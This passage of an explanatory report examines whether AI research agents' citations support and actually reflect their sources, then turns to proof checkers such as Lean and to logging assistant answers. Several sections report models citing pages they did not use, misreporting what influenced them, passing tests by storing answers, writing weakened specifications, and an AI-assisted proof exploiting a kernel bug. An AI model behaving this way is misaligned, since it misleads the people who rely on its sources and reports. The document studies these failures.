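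Errors like these can change a score a lot. Suppose 80 out of 100 citations are good, and a judge rejects 30 per cent of the good ones and accepts 10 per cent of the bad ones. It passes 56 good citations and 2 bad ones, so the measured rate is 58 per cent instead of 80. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, and Leung and colleagues used a single report full of deliberate traps, so nobody can simply correct one study with the other's error rates. Strict judging is unlikely to explain the whole decline with search depth. Even if the judge rejected 47 per cent of good citations, GPT-5.4's final score of 17 per cent would imply a true rate of about 32 per cent at most.

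Other tests of deep research agents give quite different results. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy is 78 to 94 per cent on the benchmark DeepResearch Bench, and that the best system scores only 65 per cent for citation quality on another benchmark, DRACO. Figures for citation support mean little unless the reader knows how they were scored.

### Evidence from medicine, law and news

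*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of medical references by Wu and colleagues. Across seven models, between 50 and 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements were unsupported. The rate per response is higher than the rate per statement because one unsupported statement is enough to make a response count as not fully supported. If each of ten statements independently has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, about 60 per cent of responses will be fully supported.

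In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set newer models a stricter task. Fourteen models answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes from four clinical guidelines, and were told to follow every claim with an exact quotation. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two human markers. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of the claims. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6 per cent of its claims.

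Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 645 claims. Only two of these claims had no support at all, and no quotation contradicted its claim. When support was partial, the claim usually contained a detail that was missing from the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not mention the twelfth week. In 40 other claims, the model made a stronger recommendation than the guideline did, as when "should" becomes "must".

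Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections given to the model. When the judge searched those sections, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 92.7 per cent for GPT-5.4. The models had often quoted too little rather than inventing the detail, and explicitly prompting them for quotations covering every point improved most models' scores. Zhang and colleagues call this a near-best case because the guidelines contained the answer to every question.

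GPT-5 Mini had the lowest support rate of the 11 commercial models in Onweller and colleagues' study, at 39 per cent, but the highest of all 14 in this one, at 78 per cent. Writing a report from the open web is very different from answering a question from a few good documents, and the task can affect the support rate more than the choice of model does. The models in these studies already have successors, which may do better on both tasks.

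The legal figures that Rao and colleagues cite come from a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 58 to 88 per cent, depending on the model and the level of court. Most such studies tested models without search, so their rates are a poor guide to current legal tools.

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) summarises earlier audits of how AI search services handle news. The services often answered questions that they could not answer accurately, and some answers included invented links or wrong citations. Publishers also affect what a service can cite by blocking the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and reputable news sites are more likely to do this than sites carrying misinformation. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's own audit of four services, few of the 25 most cited websites were news outlets.

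### Where in the system the mistakes arise

A deep research agent often consists of several models that pass text to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces citation mistakes through three open-source systems. In each, a searcher condenses webpages, a researcher component writes notes from those summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Citation recall was 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

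An LLM judge compared each unsupported sentence in a report with the material that the last component had received. If that component had invented something, left out a citation or relied on an uncited note, the judge attributed the error to it. Otherwise the judge moved back one component and repeated the test. In AI-Q, the judge attributed 84.7 per cent of the errors to the orchestrator. About 30 per cent of these were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of its internal notes, which are useless to a reader.

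This procedure tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it works backwards and stops at the first fault. In a separate sample of sentences, AI-Q's researcher component made mistakes in 70.8 per cent and its orchestrator in only 30.9 per cent. Many of the earlier mistakes may never have reached the report, but the orchestrator's mistakes could have hidden others. The judge agreed with human markers on only 76 per cent of 50 sentences.

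Components that handled one document at a time did best. AI-Q's extracts from single pages had mistakes in 3.8 per cent of cases, while its summaries of all the pages from a search had mistakes in 62.0 per cent. This gives some support to Onweller and colleagues' idea that combining many sources causes errors, although the components ran on models of different ability.

Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the single-page extracts instead of the researcher component's notes. Over 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. The standard errors on recall were three to four percentage points, so chance could account for part of the gain. Still, both changes are easy to make, and neither noticeably reduced the quality of the reports.

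### Supported claims can still mislead

A report with perfect recall and precision could still be wrong, because its sources could be wrong. A guideline may be out of date, as Zhang and colleagues point out, or a language model may have written a cited page.

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They retrieved the text of 19,154 cited pages, 73 per cent of the total. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed about 16 per cent of the retrieved pages as AI-written. The rate was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 per cent for Gemini, 9.4 per cent for Perplexity and 7.3 per cent for ChatGPT.

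The true share of AI-written pages may be higher. Pangram correctly classified all 200 human-written texts in one test, but it missed about 31 per cent of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, about 23 per cent of the cited pages were AI-written.

AI-written pages can make a citation circular, though they are not necessarily false and a person may have checked them. Suppose a model invents a drug dose, a website publishes it, and a second model finds the page and cites it. The link works, the page is relevant and it supports the claim, yet no one has any evidence for the dose. To discover this, a reader would have to find out where the website got the figure.

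An accurate page can also be the wrong one to cite if it isn't the original source. In the letter that the Oxford Internet Institute summarises, Radu and Rocher criticise authors who cite famous figures and articles but overlook the original sources, because this credits the wrong person and shows a limited understanding of the field. Radu and Rocher argue that it harms under-represented researchers most, and note that research led by women already tends to receive fewer citations than comparable research led by men.

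Language models may make the problem worse. Rao and colleagues cite a study by Algaba and colleagues of references that models generated themselves. Of the references that existed, about 90 per cent were among the most-cited 10 per cent of papers. Searching the web could widen the choice, but only if the search engine does not also favour well-known sources.

Citation recall and precision cannot detect this kind of misattribution. If a popular textbook restated the argument of Smith, the overlooked author in Earp and colleagues' example, a citation to the textbook would fully support the claim but give Smith no credit.

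## Did the model use the source it cites?

A page can fully support a claim without having affected what the model wrote. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that receives a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from its weights and then cited a document that agreed. The text and the citation are the same either way, so a reader can't tell which happened.

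Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped to cause the statement. A citation that meets only the first two conditions is correct but unfaithful, and they call the process behind it post-rationalisation. Systems that write first and look for sources afterwards always post-rationalise, because a page found later cannot have influenced the text. When a model has the documents in its input before it answers, its citations may be faithful or post-rationalised, and researchers have to change something and observe the effect to tell which.

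### Four copied words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the AI company Cohere had trained to cite documents. They copied a short phrase from the model's answer into another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when they picked it at random, and in 57 per cent when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited before. They did not measure how often the model would have cited these documents without the planted phrase.

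Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that comparison, using much smaller models. Their version has four steps:

1. The model receives a question and five passages, and writes an answer in which every sentence ends with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer and add them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
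3. They ask the question again and check whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.
4. They subtract the rate at which the model cites that passage without the planted words.

In one case, researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the input and still supported the claim.

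For passages that the model had ignored, the rate in step 4 is zero. The software always picked the most probable token, so deleting the four words restores the original input and therefore the original answer. The comparison mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without planting, 100 per cent of the answers cited such a passage somewhere, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. After planting, 79 to 90 per cent of the new answers did, so planting did not raise the rate.

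The main results are for relevant passages that the model had not cited. They give the share of claims whose citation moved to the altered passage:

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (other webpages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

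For the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about one citation in seven moved on NQ and HAGRID, but only one in 11 on QAMPARI and one in 35 on RAGTruth, so a single rate can't describe a model across datasets.

The other three models are search agents that their developers made from the base model by rewarding it for correct final answers. None was significantly more faithful than the base model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This is not surprising, since the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited. However, the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a fall from 14 to 10 per cent. Seven points is half the base model's rate on NQ and more than its rate on RAGTruth. All four models have seven billion weights, and each received the same five fixed passages, although the agents had learned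 to run their own searches. Larger agents that choose their own sources may behave differently.

The planting test shows how loosely a citation can be tied to the content of a passage, but it does not establish that the answer came from the weights. The model may have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 both times and cited the wrong source the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent explanation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and passage 4 now contained some of the claim's words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. The test also does not show that one in seven of the original citations was unfaithful, because the model's first citation, to the article about Ledger, may have been entirely faithful.

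### Changing the fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where an answer came from, by changing the fact itself. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number has relied on the passages, and one that repeats the original has relied on its weights. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the phone came out on 29 June 1967. When the passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, the model wrote the original date, 1037, but still cited two of the passages.

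Within one model family, the share of answers that came from the weights rose from 1.2 per cent for a model with half a billion weights to 13.3 per cent for one with 14 billion. The highest share overall was 15.7 per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B, so size is not the only factor. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 per cent of the answers from the weights carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. Abbas and colleagues did not test models as large as current commercial ones, which are far larger.

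These rates depend on how far the new date is from the original. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6 per cent of cases when the new one was two to five years out, and in 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years out. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were 8.5 and 17.6 per cent. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the small changes give the fairer estimate. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the false date but objected to it, for instance when the passages gave 2029 as the year the television series *Jersey Shore* ended. These answers were counted as coming from the passages.

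Small mistakes in the procedure also affect the results. At first, the researchers forgot to change the passages' titles, so the model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting the titles roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether a page supports a claim cannot reveal where the claim came from, because a model that answers from memory picks a page that agrees with it. That is true of unedited pages, but their experiment is weaker evidence for it than they suggest, because the answers from memory contradicted the edited passages they cited. A competent checker should notice that an answer gives 1037 where the page gives 1866, but the small checking models still failed to separate these answers from the rest.

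### Taking documents away

Removing a document and asking the question again can test whether a model used it, without requiring any false facts. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a model with three billion weights that was given ten documents and asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the question's writers had marked as evidence. Faizan and Alharthi then removed each document in turn and measured how much the answer and its citations changed. By their measure, one of the two cited documents had little influence, while seven of the eight uncited ones had a lot.

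This example is less striking than it looks. The influence scores run from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.97, so if that average covers all ten documents, even the lowest score was at least 0.7. That would mean removing any one document changed most of the output. The measure compares words, so a document could score highly because the model reworded its answer after a small change in the input, even if its conclusion stayed the same. The researchers also set the cut-off for "influential" no lower than the median score, which ranks the documents against one another but does not show that any of them mattered.

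Removal can also miss real influence, as it can with training documents, because another passage or the model's own weights may supply the same fact. Abbas and colleagues tested removal scores on data where they knew which answers had come from the weights. When they compared an answer from the weights with one from the passages, the scores correctly distinguished the two only 54 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A better method, which compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages, was right about 79 per cent of the time. Even so, most of the answers it flagged as coming from the weights were false alarms. The method mainly detects what a model knows, and models often know a fact without relying on that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could state 220 of the facts without any passages, yet it followed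 the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

Removal works better when the information points to an answer that the model would not otherwise give. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used removal in *Did the Model Use That?* to test whether models can report what influenced them. They included a user's suggested answer with each question, and told the model to finish by naming any information its answer relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once in those four tries, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it gave that answer three or four times, they counted the suggestion as not influential.

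GPT-5.5 mentioned the suggestion in 55 per cent of the cases where it had been influential, and left it out in 77 per cent of the cases where it had not. That averages 66 per cent, and none of the eleven leading models tested did better. A model that always or never mentioned the suggestion would score 50 per cent. Nine of the eleven mentioned influential suggestions in less than a third of cases.

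Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own answers, after correcting the final line of each to match the result of the removal test. Scores rose from 49–80 per cent to 85–90 per cent. This supports Khan and Bhuyan's view that developers have to train for faithfulness directly and can't expect it as a by-product of correct answers. The improvement partly carried over to kinds of information the training did not cover. But a model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of other information, such as retrieved passages.

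### The smallest text that gives the same answer

A third approach is to look for the smallest part of the input that still produces the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a system built to do this. In one example, journalists are building a database of police use of force from more than 1.5 million pages of records. A model reads a 35-page file and names the officer involved, and someone then has to check the name.

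BLIP divides the file into blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and answer. In one version, it gives the model the top block, then the top two, adding blocks until the model produces its original answer. It then deletes sentences from those blocks, restoring any whose removal changes the answer. At the end, removing any remaining sentence would change the answer. The journalist can read those few sentences instead of 35 pages, and the search costs about as much as asking the original question.

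Asking a model which sentences it relied on is less dependable. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the sentences it had named as evidence, it reproduced its answer 74 per cent of the time. Gemini 2 Flash did so about half the time. Both models are old, and newer ones may be better at this.

BLIP finds text that is enough to produce the answer, which may not be the text that produced it the first time. If the officer's name appears in both an incident summary and a court report, BLIP could return either. For some questions, the result is useless. For example, a model asked for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 will answer 3, but so will a model given only the number 3. A model that learned the answer in training may need hardly any text, so the method suits private records better than general knowledge. Lin and colleagues also point out that text that is enough for the model may not convince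 a person.

### What happens inside the model

All these tests treat the model as a closed box. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied selected activations from one run into the other. After each change, they measured whether the model became more likely to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop.

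The decision to cite depends on multiple components, none of which controls it alone. Early in the calculation, the model detects that "Uganda" appears in both the document and the question. Copying the activations at that word in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Many later components add to this signal, and disrupting certain ones individually removed more than 60 per cent of the model's tendency to cite. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that affected the citation most. This suggests that the model cites partly because names match, which would fit the Heath Ledger case.

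Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite may run in parallel to the production of the answer. Their best evidence is that making the components involved in citing 20 per cent stronger restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not test directly whether the two processes overlap. They also studied only one fairly small model, mostly with a single short document in its input.

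### Sources without credit

The opposite failure occurs when a system uses a page and does not cite it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* examines individual claims in answers that drew on web searches. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of all claims were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. At least another 15 to 20 per cent had no support in cited or uncited pages, and may have come from the model's weights. These unsupported claims were also the least accurate. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, ChatGPT's averaged 2.84, compared with 3.33 for claims supported only by uncited pages and 3.47 for claims supported by the nearest citation.

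A page in the search results can support a claim that the model would have made without it, which is also why a correct citation may be unfaithful. Nobody removed or altered the uncited pages to see whether the answers changed, so the findings don't show that the systems took up to half their claims from pages they didn't credit.

Companies' own logs may also be incomplete. LMArena, a website where people compare AI models, collected about 14,000 answers and their search logs from search-enabled models in March and April 2025. Perplexity's models typically listed ten pages per answer and left about five of them uncited. Gemini models gave no citations in 92 per cent of their answers, although in about a third of them they had not searched at all. OpenAI's models appeared to credit almost every page they had read, but 7 per cent of the pages they cited were missing from their logs, so the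 logs probably left out other pages too. A company can appear to credit a larger share of its sources by disclosing fewer of the pages its models read. These models are now out of date, but outsiders still depend on what companies choose to log.

### When faithfulness matters

For someone checking a single fact, faithfulness matters little. If a reader opens the document about Berlin and finds the claim there, they have verified it, however the model arrived at it. An unfaithful citation can even be slightly better evidence than a faithful one. Zhou and colleagues observe that a model's agreement with a user's suggested answer supports that answer only if the model would have given it anyway. Likewise, a model that would have made a claim without the document adds independent support for it, unless it learned the claim from that document during training. Faithfulness doesn't make a claim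 true either, since the answer that dated the iPhone to 1967 was faithful to its source.

Wallat and colleagues reply that documents in law and medicine are often too complex for a reader to judge whether they support a claim, so it would help to know that the model used them. This is a reasonable point, but using a document doesn't guarantee understanding it, so the reader still needs someone who can judge the document. When Zhang and colleagues tested models with clinical guidelines in their input, the models sometimes changed "should" to "must".

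Whether the system used the source it cites matters more when the citation is meant to give credit. A news site whose report supplied today's answer has a claim to credit only because the system used its page, and it loses visitors if the system cites another page that happens to agree. Academic priority is an exception, since credit for publishing a finding first doesn't depend on which paper the system used.

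Whether the model used the source also matters to anyone who has to correct an error or predict what a system will do next. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates its help page. If its AI assistant has been relying on that page, it will tell the next customer 14 days. If the assistant learned the old policy in training, it may keep answering 30 days and citing the page, as Qwen2.5-7B did with the Seljuk Empire, and further edits to the page won't help. Before the change, every answer was correct and matched the cited page, so checking the citations could not have revealed the problem. The shop could have found it by changing the number in a test copy of the page and asking again. This test requires no access to the model's weights.

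## Which answers can be checked without knowing where they came from?

Anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing where the answer came from. Finding the two numbers takes longer. Someone who divides 8,051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, reaches the first that goes in exactly on the 23rd try. For very large numbers the difference becomes enormous, and online encryption depends on it, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a newsletter on mathematics and AI, points out. Computer scientists call the problems a computer can solve quickly P, and those whose solutions it can check quickly NP. Most believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

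An answer is self-certifying if a reader can check it from the answer alone. Such answers are the clearest evidence that people can verify some of an opaque system's output, and AI models produced some remarkable ones in 2026.

### A conjecture refuted in one post

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post.

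The conjecture concerns maps that move each point to a new place according to polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. According to the conjecture, it could not send two distant points to the same place either. The counterexample is

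F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Checking it takes two steps. The first is to calculate the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. The second is to find two points that map to the same point, and (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of its image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero.

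The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, because about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel out. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

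Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation for its answer. Mathematicians have since worked out much of why the map behaves as it does, which made the result more interesting but no more certain. Nobody had to trace the map to Fable's training data to check it, either. This one case refutes the general claim that an answer can't be checked if we can't see how it was produced.

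### What a proof checker does

Few mathematical results are as easy to check as this one. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On an ordinary cube, which has six sides, an ant walking along the edges can get from any corner to any other in at most three steps. The conjecture was that the number of steps needed never grows faster than some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026, reports Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. (This is not the Kalai who studied hallucination.)

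The disproof also relies on counterexamples, but they are far too large to write down. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, puts the smallest at 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. Readers therefore need a proof that these shapes exist and have the stated property. Huiberts had not read the proof but believed the result because it came with a certificate from Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians. (Huiberts credits the figure for the dimension to "the robot", presumably a chatbot, and it has no certificate.)

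A formal proof is one that someone, usually a computer, has checked all the way down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains. In Lean this works roughly as follows:

1. A person or an AI writes the statement in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof, usually in a kind of shorthand.
3. Lean expands the shorthand into a full proof, in which every step specifies the rule and the earlier results it uses.
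4. A small program called the kernel checks every step, and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

One rule, for example, lets a proof conclude B from "if A, then B" together with A. If the proof supplies C where the rule needs A, the kernel rejects it, even if B is true. The kernel checks this by comparing symbols, which takes no mathematical judgement.

Subramanian's lecture notes *Lean* (2026) describe the design of Lean's proof checker as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". The kernel examines only the finished proof, so its check doesn't depend on whether the software that expands the author's shorthand has bugs, or whether the author is a professor, a crank or a language model.

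Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Errors in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture was false. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it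 too, because the version in use had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after someone reported the problem.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was unimpressed by independent checkers and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. De Moura partly answered this two days later, reporting that an AI-assisted search had found more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. But people found these bugs by looking for them, so they do not show that a second checker has ever exposed a false proof that mathematicians believed.

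Lean now comes with four extra kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it can never accept a proof of a contradiction. The original kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, and a bug in the software that compiles or runs con-leche could still cause errors, so there is also a version in Rust, which is very unlikely to be affected by the same bug. Breitner, who supervised the work, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people rushed to use con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge published it in November.

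Who wrote a proof therefore does not affect whether it is valid, but it can affect how carefully people should check it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends stricter checks for them. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

Benjamin Friedman (2026), in *Human skepticism and formal verification*, objects that believing a theorem because Lean has checked it is "basically an appeal to authority". This fairly describes most people, who neither read the proof nor run the check. Running it can also be hard. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes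 of memory, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Still, anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the check and should get the same result, which is not true of an expert's opinion.

### Tests and proofs for software

Programmers usually check software with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Formal verification instead proves that the program has a stated property for every input the proof covers.

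Slides by de Moura give an example that uses both. An AI converted zlib, a file compression library, from the language C into Lean. The new version passed the test suite. The AI then proved that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and decompressing it again returns the original, at every compression level. Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible files of just 100 bytes.

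AI systems are also producing proofs about code that people already use. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used two AI provers to complete correctness proofs for cryptographic code written in Rust, as part of an Ethereum Foundation project. They say that the AI cannot compromise the soundness of the proofs because Lean's kernel checks each one. That seems right, but the proofs are about a Lean translation of the code, so the translation software must also be correct. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. A C compiler turns C code into instructions for a processor.

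### Proving the wrong statement

The zlib theorem would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged, without compressing it. Such a program would pass any test that only compared the decompressed file with the original. A program can also pass tests by storing the expected answers, even if it fails on every other input. Training a model to pass tests rewards storing answers as much as doing the task.

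Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but "not whether it is the intended statement", according to its manual. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a formal version that doesn't exclude zero is false. That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false version.

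A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The misstated version in effect requires only that the sum of the two primes minus the target be zero, so 3 + 3 satisfies it for 20 and for every other even number from 6 up. All six kernels in the test correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated version is true, even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

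The same gap appears in real work, without intent to mislead. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. On the other hand, all three papers withdrawn by mid-November because of a sign error had no Lean code.

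Reading the statement usually takes much less work than reading the proof, but not always. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

A formal proof can also differ from the written one it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about a cubic polynomial with an incorrect proof that factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, so the Lean check did not support the argument they had submitted. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper needs four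 extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. The theorem is still proved, but anyone reusing a step from the written paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

Bastounis and colleagues also show that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Like the diagonal argument about hallucination, this result concerns the worst case and does not prevent a competent mathematician from reading a single statement and deciding what it means.

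For software, the problem is worse if the model also writes the specification, the formal description of what the program should do. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that a verified program then certifies "whatever the model chose to state", and that weakened specifications occur in practice. People who rely on such code should write the specification themselves, or at least read it.

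### Answers without a built-in check

A proof shows only that a claim follows from its premises. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026) describes an AI system that formalised 505 of the 509 items it attempted from a standard textbook on quantum computing and corrected 24 errors in the book. The system keeps the postulates of physics separate from the mathematics. The proof checker Lean can check that a result follows from those postulates, but only experiments can establish that the postulates hold in nature.

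Likewise, only part of the meropenem answer can be checked from its text. Arithmetic was enough to show that its daily dose and hourly rate contradicted each other, but the right dose depends on what happens to patients and cannot be calculated from the answer. Checking the date of an opera's premiere requires documents from the time. Software can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists, but whether the argument helps the client is a matter of judgement. To check claims like these, a reader has to go to sources or experts.

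Models may also be improving faster where checks exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One plausible reason is that the last stage of training rewards answers that software can check, and a proof checker can grade millions of attempts without a person. If the gap is growing as they describe, a model's success in mathematics is weak evidence that people should trust its medical or legal answers by default. The gap is hard to measure, though, because people disagree about what counts as a good answer to an open-ended question, and even expert standards for a drug dose can conflict.

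## Can anyone prove later which system produced an answer, and how?

Suppose a shop cut its refund period to 14 days, and a customer claims that the shop's AI assistant promised a 30-day refund a week after the change. The shop denies it. The dispute is about what the assistant wrote, so legal experts and policy documents can't settle it. The evidence is the customer's screenshot, which is easy to fake, and the shop's log, which its staff could have edited.

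Ordinary software can save a system's inputs and outputs. Showing that nobody has altered the record takes more care, and showing that a particular model wrote the text is harder still.

### What a useful record holds

The table lists what the shop would need to save, with a question that each item could answer in the dispute.

| Item | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The customer's messages, including earlier ones | Was the customer asking about an order placed before the change? |
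| The hidden instructions | Had the shop told the assistant about the new policy? |
| The exact model version | Is the model that made the mistake still answering customers? |
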